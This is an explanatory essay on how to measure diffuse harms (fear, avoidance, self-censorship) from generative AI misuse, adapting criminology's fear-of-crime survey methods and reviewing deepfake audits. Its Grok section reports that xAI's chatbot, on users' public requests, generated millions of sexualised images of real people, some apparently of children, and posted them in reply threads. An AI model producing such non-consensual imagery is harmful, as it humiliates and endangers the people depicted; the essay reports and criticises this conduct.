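# Measuring fear, avoidance and self-censorship caused by the misuse of generative AI

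## What counts of incidents record and what they miss

Some people use generative AI to make images, video, speech and text that humiliate, deceive or threaten others. Governments, researchers and campaign groups mostly measure this misuse by counting incidents, such as fake images on a website or frauds in police files. These counts leave out people who have not been targeted but have heard about the misuse and now worry, take down their photographs or leave calls unanswered. Criminologists have studied the same kind of effect, which they call "fear of crime", since the 1960s, mostly with population surveys. Anyone assessing AI misuse can use their methods, but will face the same disputes about them.

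Synthetic sexual imagery means sexual or nude images or video of a real person, made or altered with AI without that person's consent. It is often called "deepfake pornography", a term campaigners reject because "pornography" suggests consent. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) begins its history in December 2017, when Reddit users made nude pictures of women celebrities with a face-swapping model. The early software required technical skill, but a "nudifier" app now needs one ordinary photograph, from a yearbook or a social media post, and a few minutes. Women are the usual targets, partly by design. DeepNude, a 2019 app, could not produce images of men because its makers had trained it only on images of women.

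Impersonation is the use of AI to imitate a real person's face, voice or writing to deceive others. Free Press Unlimited's *AI-Driven violence threatens journalists' safety and press freedom* includes the case of Gabriel Mellqvist, a Swedish financial journalist who appeared in a fake AI-generated advertisement for an investment platform. Impersonation can wrong both the person imitated and the person who believes the imitation and pays the fraudster.

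### The basic terms

AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized violence in the digital sphere* describes a case in the German state of Baden-Württemberg in which a student made fake nude images of a female student from a class photo. The girl in the images is a victim, meaning someone who has been depicted, impersonated, deceived or threatened. Jana, a hypothetical girl in the same class, is a non-victim because none of this has happened to her, as far as she knows. She would still be a non-victim if the victim were her best friend.

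When a boy at the next table points his phone at her, Jana feels fear, an emotional reaction to a perceived threat at a particular time. In the evenings she keeps thinking about the beach pictures on her profile. This is worry, which is repeated thought about a possible future harm, with or without an immediate threat. If asked how likely she is to be next, she might say one in ten. That estimate is her perceived risk, which is a belief rather than an emotion, and it can differ from how afraid or worried she is. Jana could think the chance is tiny and still lie awake, while a calmer classmate might put it at one in three and sleep well.

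Jana leaves the swimming club because its members film their races. This is avoidance, which means trying to escape a harm by not doing something one would otherwise have done. She also deletes the beach pictures and stops posting new ones. This is self-censorship, the kind of avoidance in which people withhold speech, images or other expression. If thirty girls at the school do something similar, each loses a little and the total may be considerable, but the school's incident log would still have one entry. Such a loss, spread over many people whom nobody targeted, is called diffuse harm.

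### Ways of counting

An incident count covers recorded events of misuse, or the people directly targeted by them. The simplest kind is a database to which people report their own cases. Free Press Unlimited used the Mapping Media Freedom Monitor, where journalists in Europe report attacks and intimidation. It held 58 incidents involving AI between 2022 and 2026, including 17 scams that exploited a journalist's name or reputation. A database like this is useful for learning what kinds of incident happen but is poor evidence of how often they happen, since a rise in entries may only mean that more journalists have heard of the database.

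Police statistics have a similar weakness, which a German survey has measured. German criminologists call the offences that police know about the *Hellfeld* ("lit field") and the rest the *Dunkelfeld* ("dark field"). They study the *Dunkelfeld* through victimisation surveys, in which researchers ask a sample of the population what others have done to them, whether or not they reported it. The largest recent German one covering digital abuse is LeSuBiA, for which researchers questioned 15,479 people between July 2023 and January 2025. It included "digital violence in the narrow sense", meaning acts possible only with digital tools, including deepfakes, fake profiles and the misuse of someone's identity. Leitgöb-Guzy and Bieber report in *Ergebnisse der Dunkelfeldstudie „Lebenssituation, Sicherheit und Belastung im Alltag (LeSuBiA)“ I* that police learned of 2.4 per cent of such cases experienced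 by women and 0.9 per cent of those experienced by men.

Multiplying a police figure for deepfakes by forty would not give a reliable estimate, because the category also includes the publication of private information, abuse in online games and tampering with smart-home devices, and people may report some of these far more readily than others. Still, no plausible adjustment would make police files a usable measure of how common such abuse is.

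The same survey shows why it matters whether a study counts people or events. Over five years, 7.1 per cent of men and 5.1 per cent of women had experienced digital violence in the narrow sense. Outside relationships, though, women reported 1,222 cases per 1,000 women, while men reported 257 per 1,000 men. Fewer women were affected, but those who were experienced it repeatedly.

Victimisation surveys are the best of the counts because they include cases that nobody reported. They still miss cases the victim doesn't know about, and a woman may never learn that a stranger has made a fake image of her. Questions about what happened to the respondent also miss Jana. Leitgöb-Guzy and Bieber have figures on fear (women averaged 3.1 on a seven-point scale, men 2.1), but they asked people who had experienced digital violence how they felt in that situation.

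Researchers can avoid relying on victims to come forward by looking for the material itself. Some search websites known to host it for the names of people in a defined group. Ding and colleagues recount that in 2024 the American Sunlight Project, a Washington organisation that investigates online harms, did this for the US Congress and found 26 members depicted, 25 of them women. Other researchers count the images that a particular AI system generates. The two most prominent counts of 2026 used these two methods.

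### The audit of European parliamentarians

Shultz (2026), *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, published in September, reports a search for the names of 5,872 sitting members of the national parliaments of all 27 EU countries. Between 16 and 20 July 2026, Benjamin Shultz searched 160 domains known to host deepfake pornography, "celebrity leaks" or intrusive candid pictures of women in public life. He used Google's search interface, so nobody had to download or store any of the material. He found the names of 138 women and nine men, or about one woman in 14 and one man in 500. After adjustment for age, seniority, politics, migration background and national law, women's odds of appearing in the results were 33 times men's.

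Shultz classed the 147 people as "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography and sorted the hits into six categories. One covers sites that actively host synthetic sexual imagery of the person. Others cover what the brief calls "gateways", pages that place a politician's biography, sometimes with ordinary photographs, beside a link to a nudifier app. The count also includes leftover search records and pages on domains that the authorities have since removed. Eight of the nine men appeared only in leftover records that led to no findable page. A politician whose portrait appears beside a nudifier link is clearly at risk, but she becomes a victim in the strict sense only when somebody uses the link. Therefore, not all of the 138 women are known victims of synthetic sexual imagery. A few of the active depictions, fewer than ten, may also have been made with ordinary photo editing.

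Shultz tested for false matches by searching for 100 invented names. Only seven produced hits, and those happened to be the names of real adult performers. This is reassuring about the general pattern, but it also shows why raw search hits should be checked before they are published.

The number also depends on when and where researchers look. Shortly before publication, the Manhattan District Attorney's Office seized eight domains, which ended the exposure of 19 members. Google still returned 47 records from another site more than a month after its seizure. The choice of sites and countries may matter even more. Shultz's blog post for the European Digital Media Observatory, also titled *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, gave preliminary results for about 2,200 members of parliament in eight democracies and two dozen domains. In that sample, legislators in countries with explicit laws against such imagery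 were less likely to appear, and seniority predicted little. In the larger audit, the laws made no visible difference and senior women were much more exposed. Only the gap between women and men appeared in both samples, so it is the one result an assessor should rely on heavily.

Any search of this kind will miss images that people make with software on their own computers and share in private chats, because search engines do not index them. A search for names will also miss images with no name attached. Shultz concludes that outsiders cannot reasonably estimate the scale of the problem until platforms and web hosts cooperate.

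Better cooperation would not fix the other omission, which is avoidance by people with no recorded incident. The search returned nothing for 5,725 of the members in the audit, and the data do not show whether any of them stopped posting family pictures, turned down a television interview or decided against standing again. The audit also leaves out people such as a local councillor who read about the 138 and chose not to run for parliament. Shultz notes that nobody has yet assessed the direct impact of such imagery on democracy. The brief also mentions that governments now warn parents, schools and sports teams to take care when they post photographs of children. People who withhold pictures on that advice do so because of AI misuse, but an audit of deepfake sites would not record their decision.

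### Grok on X

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's company, which also owns the social network X. Grok has an account on X, and users can prompt it in public replies. In late December 2025, large numbers of users began asking it to undress the people in other users' photographs or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results in the same thread. Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok produced more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). X restricted the feature to paying users on 8 or 9 January (accounts differ) and announced further limits in the middle of the month.

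Several groups tried to count how many of the images were sexual. Conger and fellow *New York Times* reporters used one AI model to find images of women among 525,000 of them and another to judge whether an image was sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which researches online hate and disinformation, scaled up from a random sample of 20,000, as described in The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, used an AI model to describe another 20,000 images for AI Forensics, a European non-profit. In the most careful count, which came later, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026, *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*) collected two million public conversations with Grok and analysed about 50,000 in which it had produced an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of them, and a human annotator confirmed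 1,526.

| Count | Period | Material examined | What qualified | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December – 1 January | 20,000 images | A person in minimal attire | 53% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December – 8 January | 20,000 of 4.6 million images | A sexualised image of a man, woman or child | 65%, about 3 million |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 – 7 January | 525,000 images | A sexualised image of a woman | At least 41%, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
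| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February – 27 March | 50,041 conversations | An explicit request for intimate imagery of a real person, with which Grok complied | 2.94–3.05% |

Sampling error explains almost none of the gap between 41 and 65 per cent. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the Center's raw figure as 12,995 images out of 20,000, so the margin of error is under one percentage point. The two counts also used different definitions. The Center included men and children and treated swimwear as revealing clothing, while the *Times* counted only women and aimed to be conservative. Sampling error matters more for the Center's estimate of 23,338 sexualised images of children, which is based on only 101 images. The true figure could easily be a fifth higher or lower.

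A count of images also does not show how many people were victims. The Center did not see the original pictures or the users' requests, and acknowledged that it could not tell edited photographs from newly invented scenes, or know whether the person had agreed. People tend to drop such qualifications when they repeat figures. Shultz, citing the Center, describes all three million images as non-consensual. The detection company Copyleaks watched a stream of Grok images on 31 December and counted roughly one non-consensual sexualised image a minute, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*, while the Center's total works out at about 190 a minute. Both can be honest descriptions of the material each organisation examined.

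It would be a more serious error to read the last row of the table as showing that sexualised images fell from 65 per cent of Grok's output to 3 per cent. Fontana and colleagues applied a much narrower test and have no data from before X's restrictions. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) provides a better before-and-after comparison, in which the share of images showing people in minimal attire drops from around half to below 10 per cent by 13–14 January. That was a real fall in what Grok posted publicly on X, but Grok's separate app and website went on producing far more explicit material, most of which public counts miss. Fontana and colleagues also say they did not measure deleted conversations, later resharing or the experiences of victims.

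None of these counts covers the people who saw the abuse. Bouchaud found that 95.3 per cent of posts calling on Grok were replies to someone else's post, so the abuse took place where the target's own followers could see it. In one thread, a teenager had asked Grok for a harmless picture of herself as a ballerina, and other users then demanded a bikini and then something close to pornography. Some people reading the thread may have deleted their own photographs. X's overall traffic would not reveal this, because a total can rise while one group of users posts less. The company's head of product announced record engagement on 6 January. To find out, researchers would have to survey the women concerned, and the episode's exact dates would help in comparing their behaviour before and after.

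### How fear became a subject of its own

American criminologists found the same omission in the 1960s. A presidential commission on crime sponsored the country's first large victimisation surveys because it suspected that police figures missed a lot of crime. Interviewers found far more crime than the police had recorded. They also asked people how safe they felt, and fear was widespread, even among people who had not suffered a crime. A regular national survey followed in the 1970s, and questions about walking in one's neighbourhood became the standard measure of fear.

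After hundreds of studies, Williams, McShane and Akers (2000), in *Worry About Victimization*, described the result as the discovery of two kinds of victims: people who suffer an assault or a theft, and people harmed by the fear of crime, whether or not they have experienced one. They thought the second kind of harm was potentially greater than the first, except for grievous bodily harm, because of long-term stress and the changes people make to their lives. This comparison is a conjecture, and calling both groups victims makes it harder to test, because an assessor needs to know how much of the loss falls on people who have not experienced a crime. Their review also reports that levels of fear did not follow levels of crime from place to place. Fear may have causes other than crime, or the survey questions may have measured something other than fear. Criminologists have argued about the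 wording ever since.

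## Deciding which fears and precautions count as harm

A survey might find that half of a country's adults have changed what they do online because of deepfakes. This would be much more serious if most of them had stopped sharing pictures of their families than if they had only tightened a privacy setting. An assessor needs to decide which changes count as harm before writing any questions, since nobody can separate the harmful changes from the harmless ones afterwards if the question was vague.

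### Three tests and four cases

An assessor could count worry as a harm when it is distressing enough to make someone's life noticeably worse. Another test is whether people have given up an activity they valued. The assessor could also count the time and money people spend on precautions. All three tests seem less reasonable when applied to actual cases.

A man reads about nudifier apps and sets his social media account to private. It takes him a minute and he never thinks about it again, so he has suffered no harm worth recording by any of the tests. The same setting could cost an illustrator much of her income if strangers find her work through her account.

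A family agrees on a code word, which a relative who phones in trouble must give to prove that the voice is real and not an AI copy. This costs one slightly awkward conversation. Small costs add up quickly, though: ten minutes in each of a million households is about 167,000 hours. Hardly anyone in those households has lost anything they would notice, so the cost test needs a minimum below which the assessor ignores the time. (Putting a money value on the hours is a separate problem.)

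Jana, the schoolgirl who deleted her beach pictures, has lost something if she enjoyed sharing them. A classmate who stopped posting the same week may already have been bored with it. Their behaviour looks the same from outside, so an assessor can only tell the two cases apart by asking what posting meant to each of them.

A woman who turns down a nomination for the local council because she expects someone to make fake nude images of her may feel relieved. She also saves several hundred hours and the cost of a campaign, so she is better off by the distress and cost tests. Only the lost-activity test captures her loss, and it leaves out the voters who would have elected her.

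An assessment should therefore use lost activity as its main test of harm, and separately record the distress of people who lie awake worrying but don't change what they do. It should not combine everything into a single score, because a million people agreeing on code words could easily outweigh all the women who decided not to stand for office.

### Functional fear

Criminologists faced a similar problem with precautions against crime, such as locking doors and taking taxis late at night. Jackson and Gray (2010), in *Functional fear and public insecurities about crime*, argued that some worry is a useful defence because it leads people to take sensible care. They used a survey of Londoners to separate this functional fear from dysfunctional fear, which reduces quality of life.

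The method needs only a few questions. Respondents first say whether they worry about crime, and those who don't go into an "unworried" group. The others say whether they take precautions and whether the precautions make them feel safer. Finally, they say how much the worry and the precautions each lower their quality of life. People have functional fear if they take precautions, feel safer as a result, and report that neither the worry nor the precautions lower their quality of life. About a quarter of the worried Londoners met all these conditions.

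Lee, Jackson and Ellis (2020), in *Functional and Dysfunctional Fear of Crime in Inner Sydney*, later applied the scheme to 409 telephone interviews from 2016. They also cite a second London study, by Gray, Jackson and Farrall (2011), which gives shares for the whole sample. Solymosi, Jackson and colleagues (2021), in *Functional and dysfunctional fear of COVID-19*, adapted the questions to worry about catching the virus and put them to about 1,100 people in May 2020.

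| Survey | Unworried | Functional | Dysfunctional | Functional, as a share of the worried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, crime (Gray, Jackson and Farrall) | 65% | 8% | 27% | 23% |
| Inner Sydney, crime (Lee and colleagues) | 52% | 6% | 42% | 13% |
| Ten British cities, COVID-19 (Solymosi and colleagues) | 37% | 19% | 45% | 29% |

The periods differ (a year in Sydney, three weeks for COVID-19), so the table doesn't show which population copes best. In each survey, though, most worried people fell into the dysfunctional group. Counting all worry as harm would therefore misclassify a sizeable minority of worried people, but fewer than counting it all as harmless prudence.

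The size of that minority depends heavily on where researchers draw the line. In Sydney, 52 per cent of respondents said that worry affected their quality of life "not at all" and 31 per cent said "a little". Lee and colleagues report that worry did not reduce quality of life for 85 per cent, which is possible only if "a little" counts as no reduction. They also write that 44 per cent of the worried had functional fear, but they classified only 26 people out of 198, or 13 per cent, that way. They may have changed the cut-off, though the article doesn't explain the discrepancy. Solymosi and colleagues explicitly grouped "little" effect with none. Anyone using the scheme for AI misuse should choose the cut-off beforehand and publish results both with "a little" counted as a reduction and with it counted as none.

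The word "dysfunctional" should also be used carefully, because in the COVID-19 study it covered every worried person who failed any of the conditions, including a few who took no useful precautions but whose lives were no worse. Under that definition, someone who worries a little about voice cloning and does nothing about it would be in the same group as someone who no longer dares to answer the phone.

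The scheme has a more serious problem when applied to AI misuse, because a precaution can remove the worry that prompted it. Solymosi and colleagues classed people as unworried if they said they had not worried, even if precautions had lowered their quality of life. Jana may have stopped worrying now that her pictures are gone, and would then count as unworried. The woman who turned down the nomination might also count as unworried. Or she might be classed as having functional fear, because she took a precaution, feels safer and may not think her life is any worse. The scheme sorts worry well, but assessors should ask everyone about lost activities, including people who say they don't worry.

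A precaution can also make someone feel safer without protecting her. A private account, for example, does nothing to stop a classmate who already follows it. If the account's owner is content, her fear is still functional in Jackson and Gray's sense, and the assessor can leave it out of the harm total, but that doesn't show that private accounts prevent abuse.

The COVID-19 data give some support for not counting functional fear as harm. People with functional worry reported fewer negative emotions than the unworried did, while those with dysfunctional worry reported more. This doesn't prove that functional worry is good for people, since those who are already content may be more inclined to say that worry does them no harm. Also, 29 per cent of respondents had moved to a different group when the researchers asked again about three weeks later.

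### When people get used to a loss

Questions about quality of life rely on people knowing what they have lost. Someone who stopped posting photographs two years ago may sincerely say that she doesn't miss it. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* traces one version of this objection to the philosopher Jon Elster, who named it after the fable of the fox and the grapes. The fox can't reach the grapes, so he tells himself they are sour and stops wanting them. Elster thought people do this without noticing, because it is painful to keep wanting something out of reach. If he is right, a survey will miss some of the people who have adjusted most completely.

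One reply is to ask about things that adaptation is less likely to have altered, such as what a respondent used to post, how much she enjoyed it at the time and whether she would start again if nobody could misuse the pictures. Memory is unreliable and the last question is hypothetical, but these questions are better than asking only whether she now minds not posting.

A more radical reply comes from the economist Amartya Sen's capability approach, which judges people's wellbeing by what they are able to do and be. On this view, a girl who can't share a picture without risking a fake nude has lost a freedom, whether or not she regrets it. But girls who never wanted to share pictures have lost it too. If the assessor counts them all, the total will be close to the number of girls with a phone, and a survey would add little.

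Sometimes people who give up an activity are right that they are better off without it. Many seventeen-year-olds, for example, post less than they did at fourteen because they have come to prefer privacy. An assessor needs better grounds for overriding their answers than a personal view of how teenagers should live. The sensible course is to report a range. The lower figure would cover people who gave up an activity because of AI misuse and say they miss it. The upper figure would add those who valued the activity when they gave it up but no longer report a loss. The gap between the two figures would show readers how much the result depends on whether they count a loss as harm after people have adapted to it.

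### Fear that seems out of proportion to the risk

Some scholars instead judge fear by whether it matches the danger. Warr's encyclopedia entry *Fear of Crime* describes fear as a natural protection that becomes dysfunctional when it is out of proportion to objective risk. Jackson and Gray looked at what worry did to the person's life, so they didn't need to know the risk. The two standards can lead to opposite conclusions. If a woman stays indoors because a stalker is outside, her fear is proportionate even though it is ruining her life. A man on a very safe street who worries about burglars, buys a better lock and feels fine has a disproportionate fear that does him no harm.

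Proportion is also hard to judge. Warr notes that 40 to 50 per cent of Americans in national surveys say they are afraid to walk alone near home at night. Fewer than one person in 10,000 is a victim of homicide each year, and about one household in ten to twenty is burgled. He concludes that fear is a much larger social problem than crime. Fear does affect more people, but counting the people affected gives a moment's unease the same weight as a murder.

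Severity matters as well as probability. If someone rates one loss as a hundred times worse than another, then a one-in-1,000 chance of the first is as bad as a one-in-ten chance of the second. Warr explains that a crime provokes strong fear only if it seems both serious and likely, which is why Americans fear a burglary of their empty home more than they fear homicide. A person can be right to worry more than her neighbour about an equally likely event if it would harm her more.

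Nobody has a good figure for the probability of being targeted with synthetic sexual imagery, and the severity of the harm varies greatly with a person's job, family and community. Some people may worry about it too much, but an assessor currently can't work out how many.

### Why women report more fear than men

Researchers have debated disproportionate fear mostly in relation to women, who report more fear of crime than men although many surveys show they are victimised less. Hirtenlehner and Farrall (2014), in *Is the 'Shadow of Sexual Assault' Responsible for Women's Higher Fear*, examined fear of burglary, which affects a whole household. In 1,629 interviews from 1996 in Strathclyde, the region around Glasgow, 47 per cent of women and 35 per cent of men said they were afraid of a break-in at least some of the time.

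The overall comparison hides the fact that women are victims of sexual offences, stalking and violence by a partner more often than men, as Hirtenlehner and Farrall point out. Synthetic sexual imagery is more like these crimes than like burglary, and Shultz's audit found that women were far more exposed to it. If women worry about it more than men do, there may be no paradox to explain. The explanations for fear of other crimes are still useful, because each has different implications for what an assessor should count.

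Kenneth Ferraro argued in 1996 that sexual assault casts a "shadow" over women's other fears. A woman who imagines a burglar in the house also imagines that he might rape her, so burglary frightens her more than it frightens a man. Several North American studies supported this. Once researchers took fear of rape into account, women feared other crimes no more than men did, and in some cases less.

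Hirtenlehner and Farrall tested it more directly by asking people why burglary frightened them. Sexual assault was among the reasons for 69 per cent of women and 22 per cent of men. But when they added fear of physical attack to their statistical model, fear of sexual assault barely predicted fear of burglary. Its standardised coefficient fell from 0.17 to 0.03, compared with 0.31 for physical attack. This is weaker evidence against Ferraro than it seems, because women who gave one reason very often gave the other (a correlation of 0.63), which makes the two hard to separate. When the model used people's estimates of how likely each attack was, both predicted fear of burglary.

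Hirtenlehner, Farrall and Groß later acknowledged in *Are Women of All Age Groups Equally Affected by the Shadow* that people who fear one crime tend to fear others, so almost any fear will appear to explain the rest. They still find fear of sexual assault the most convincing explanation for women's other fears, but on theoretical grounds. If they are right, a woman's worry about a fake nude may include worry about a man who sees it and comes to her door. That distress is real and belongs in an assessment, but an assessor who adds separate totals for deepfakes, stalking and assault will count some of it several times.

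Women may also be more afraid because they expect worse consequences and have less control over them. This explanation is compatible with Ferraro's, since rape is one such consequence. The COVID-19 study offers indirect support. People with dysfunctional worry thought infection was more likely and more severe than other respondents did, and felt less able to prevent it. But worry may also have influenced these beliefs, so the data don't show which came first. Still, a woman does have little control over what happens once a stranger has her photograph. Insofar as her greater fear reflects worse consequences, it isn't excessive, and the assessor should count it in full.

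Surveys may also underestimate what women have been through. An article from the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies, a British charity, points out that women may be too afraid or embarrassed to tell an interviewer about violence at home. Their fear could then be a rational response to abuse missing from the figures. The Sydney survey is broadly consistent with this. Lee and colleagues asked respondents about harassment in public as well as more serious crimes, and about what had happened to people they knew. After they controlled for these experiences and for neighbourhood conditions, gender was mostly unrelated to worry. Women still had about 2.6 times men's odds of being in the group with dysfunctional worry more than once a week. The analysis included only 347 people, so it could easily have missed smaller differences.

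Hirtenlehner and colleagues, however, describe a consensus that personal victimisation predicts fear only weakly. If unrecorded abuse does explain some of women's fear, the harm is no smaller, but some of it is harm to victims. An assessor who classed these women as non-victims would count that direct harm as diffuse harm.

All this assumes that men report their fear truthfully. Noon notes in a thesis that explanations have concentrated on women's excessive attention to crime. Sutton and Farrall (2005), in *Gender, Socially Desirable Responding and the Fear of Crime*, examined men's answers instead. In the Strathclyde survey, 288 people had also answered a "lie scale", a set of questions to which the flattering answer is very unlikely to be true. Men who gave more of the flattering answers reported less fear, but women's scores were not related to their fear in this way. After correcting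 for this tendency, Sutton and Farrall found that men may have been more afraid than women.

That result comes from a small sample in one region thirty years ago. It also assumes that the lie scale can show how much fear a man is hiding, which is a strong assumption. But if men do hide their fear, assessors should find better ways of asking men, not reduce the women's figures to match. Underreporting by men could matter particularly for impersonation, where admitting to worry may feel like admitting that one is easy to fool.

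### Whether to count fear at all

An assessor could reasonably leave fear out of the total. Fear grows when people talk about a danger, so a campaign that warns of deepfakes, or a week of news coverage, may create some of the harm that the assessor then records. Politicians can exploit this. Gray and Farrall, in *Fear of crime is a useful political tool*, warn that British politicians of all parties have presented crime as the threat and themselves as the solution, which can encourage punitive and ineffective policies. *Untangling the fear of crime*, a Centre for Crime and Justice Studies article by Jackson, Gray and Farrall, reports that some academics want to abandon the subject and that fear has drawn attention away from large falls in crime in Britain since the 1990s.

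The same article finds that for people in safer areas, fear of crime often expresses unease about social change, so it may not be mainly about crime. Fear of AI misuse could be similar. A man who says he is very worried about deepfakes may mostly dislike what computers are doing to the world. *Reassessing the fear of crime* shows that older survey questions exaggerate everyday worry. Questions about how often people worry are meant to reduce this exaggeration. An assessor who doubts reported fear for these reasons could still count lost activities and the cost of precautions, which are easier to check than feelings.

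Such an assessment would miss people who are afraid but carry on as before. A councillor might stay in office but dread every notification on her phone. Without a measure of distress, the assessment would wrongly record no harm to her, because she has lost no activity and spent no money. Lee and colleagues cite research linking fear of crime with poorer wellbeing and weaker trust between neighbours. They also describe a loop in which fear and poor mental health make each other worse. None of this depends on whether the fear is accurate.

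Most of the arguments against counting fear are good reasons to measure it carefully and report it separately from other losses, but not to treat distress as harmless. Worry that lowers someone's quality of life should therefore count as harm even if it is exaggerated, while functional fear should be reported as a precaution and left out of the harm total. Whether the fear is exaggerated matters more when deciding how to respond. Better information may help the councillor if she overestimates the danger, but if she has judged it correctly, reassurance would mislead her, and the useful response is to stop people making the images.

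## Asking about fear and worry

In one British survey, 35 per cent of people said they were worried about being robbed, but only about 5 per cent had worried about it at least once a month. The figures differ because interviewers asked both whether people were worried and how often they had worried. Researchers measuring how many people fear AI misuse have to choose between these questions, and the choice can change the result sevenfold.

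An overall-worry question has the form "How worried are you about...?" with no time period. Respondents to a frequency question report whether they worried during a set period, such as the past year, and how many times. The dispute over these formats began with complaints about an older question that many surveys still include.

### Walking alone after dark

For decades the standard question was some version of "How safe do you feel walking alone in your neighbourhood after dark?" Warr's figure of 40 to 50 per cent of Americans afraid to walk near home at night comes from a question of this type.

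In *Measurement of Fear of Crime*, Ferraro and La Grange (1987) reviewed fifteen years of research and found that many researchers had measured perceived risk and then drawn conclusions about fear. They distinguished judgements ("I will probably be burgled") and values ("burglary is a serious problem in this country") from emotions ("I am afraid of burglars"), and wanted to keep the word "fear" for the emotion. Measures of fear and perceived risk were only moderately correlated, so a researcher who substitutes one for the other will misclassify many people.

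The question also doesn't mention crime. Williams and colleagues point out that the respondent may be thinking of dogs, traffic or the dark itself, and Etopio and Berthelot (2022), in *Defining and Measuring Fear of Crime*, add icy pavements. Jackson and Kuha (2014), in *Worry about Crime in a Cross-National Context*, also object that the area is vague, there is no time period, and the answer mixes how strongly people feel with how often. People who never walk alone after dark, probably including the most frightened, can only guess how they would feel.

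Researchers keep the old questions about fear of crime partly because new ones would break the comparison with earlier years, as Hardyns and Pauwels (2010) acknowledge in *Different measures of fear of crime and survey measurement error*. Surveys of AI misuse have few earlier results to compare with, so asking "How safe do you feel online?" would repeat most of the old questions' faults for no benefit. One respondent would think of deepfakes and another of viruses or stolen card numbers.

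### Sixty-four people asked twice

The British Crime Survey, a large victimisation survey of England and Wales, avoided some of these problems by asking people how worried they were overall about named crimes. In *Open and Closed Question*, Farrall, Bannister and colleagues (1997) tested how far answers to closed questions, which offer a fixed list of replies, can be trusted. They put such questions to 64 people and a month later interviewed the same people again, letting them answer in their own words. They found 114 mismatches between the two interviews and rated 41 of them "catastrophic", meaning flat contradictions or impossibilities, such as worrying "a lot" about the theft of a car the person didn't own.

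One man rated his worry about robbery and assault as three on a five-point scale, without being told what period to consider. In conversation he said he didn't worry, because he had been very careful since someone attacked him in the late 1970s. The researchers concluded that he had averaged his past worry, a five, with his current worry, a one.

Farrall and colleagues attributed only nine mismatches to a real change of feeling during the month. They attributed 46 to the switch between closed and open questions, 22 to the particular places and situations that came up in conversation, and 16 to people's different understandings of "worry". In 37 of the 40 open-and-closed mismatches about worry, people reported more worry when asked the closed question. If the errors had been random, about half would have gone the other way.

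The researchers also suggested, much less plausibly, that surveys may overestimate fear by as much as 23 times. The figure comes from two American surveys of older people. In one, 23 per cent said crime was a serious personal problem when asked about it in a closed question, while in the other 1 per cent named it in reply to an open question. But people mostly answer an open question like this with whatever comes to mind first, so someone with arthritis and a small pension may mention those and still be afraid of burglars.

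The study also relied on the researchers' judgement of what counted as a mismatch and what had caused it. It assumed that people are more truthful in a long conversation, which is a safe assumption for the man without a car but less safe for anyone who plays down their fear when talking to a stranger. The study gives good reason to distrust answers to closed questions about worry, but it does not provide a factor for correcting them.

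### Filter, frequency and intensity

In 2004 Stephen Farrall and David Gadd published results from a format designed to fix the time period and separate how often people are afraid from how afraid they are. It has three steps:

1. **Filter.** The interviewer asks whether, in the past year, the respondent has "ever felt fearful about the possibility of becoming a victim of crime". The answers are yes, no and can't remember.
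2. **Frequency.** Anyone who says yes hears a second question: "How frequently have you felt like this in the last year?" The interviewer writes down a number.
3. **Intensity.** The same people then answer "On the last occasion, how fearful did you feel?", choosing from four levels between "not very" and "very", or saying that they cannot remember.

The third step is to ask about the last episode, because people otherwise tend to remember and report their worst fears instead of their usual ones. The last episode may have been mild or severe, but such differences should roughly balance out over a large sample.

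Farrall and Gadd asked 977 people the questions, and 365 of them, or 37 per cent, had felt fearful in the past year. Of these, 19 per cent had felt fearful once, 17 per cent twice and 18 per cent three to five times. Another 34 per cent reported more episodes, up to 365, and 12 per cent didn't know. About 8 per cent of the whole sample, or some 78 people, had been fearful at least five times and were "quite" or "very" fearful on the last occasion.

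The same interviews could fairly be summarised as showing that more than a third of people had feared crime that year, or that one in twelve had feared it often and strongly. The second statement is slightly too strong, because the researchers asked how intense the fear was only for the most recent episode. Someone who had one terrifying evening and five moments of mild unease would be counted in the 8 per cent only if the terrifying evening came last.

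Hardyns and Pauwels later used the format with 750 people on the Belgian coast, including police officers, shopkeepers and social workers. About 21 per cent had been fearful in the past year, and 5 per cent had been fearful at least five times and highly fearful on the last occasion. The researchers had chosen people for their knowledge of the neighbourhood, so the results are more useful for comparing questions than as estimates for Belgium. On a scale of avoidance, such as staying in after dark, 53 per cent of women and 33 per cent of men scored "sometimes" or more. On the filter question, the figures were 23 and 19 per cent, and the gap was no longer statistically significant.

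Hardyns and Pauwels took this as a sign that the traditional measures are badly distorted. But avoidance is behaviour, and people may feel no fear because they avoid a place. The two figures measure different things and could both be accurate. The lesson about gender has wider support. Etopio and Berthelot (2024), in *Question Wording Matters in Measuring Frequency of Fear of Crime*, cite a meta-analysis of 114 studies in which question wording accounted for 30 per cent of the difference between women and men. An assessor comparing the gender gap for deepfakes and burglary therefore needs to ask about both in the same words.

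### Robbery in the British Crime Survey

The British Crime Survey of 2003–4 included both formats. In *Reassessing the fear of crime*, Emily Gray, Jonathan Jackson and Farrall compared the results. They had adapted the three steps to ask about "worry" and about particular crimes, including robbery.

| Answer about robbery | Share of respondents | Out of 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| "Very" or "fairly" worried | 35% | 350 |
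| Worried at least once in the past year | 15.5% | 155 |
| Worried once a month or more | About 5% | About 50 |

At least 195 of the 350 people who called themselves worried (56 per cent) could not report a single occasion of worry in the past year, because only 155 people had worried at all in that time. The number is higher if any of those 155 had described themselves as "not very worried". By the same reasoning, at most one in seven of the "worried" had worried monthly.

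These people may have understood both questions and answered them honestly. A man can truthfully say he is afraid of heights although he hasn't been near a cliff all year, because he is describing how he tends to react. A count of frightening moments would describe what happened to him. Similarly, "fairly worried about robbery" can express a standing attitude towards robbery, while the frequency question covers moments that people can recall, so neither number is a correction of the other. Gray, Jackson and Farrall were right that the older questions magnify everyday fear if readers take the answers as reports of everyday fear, as politicians and journalists usually do.

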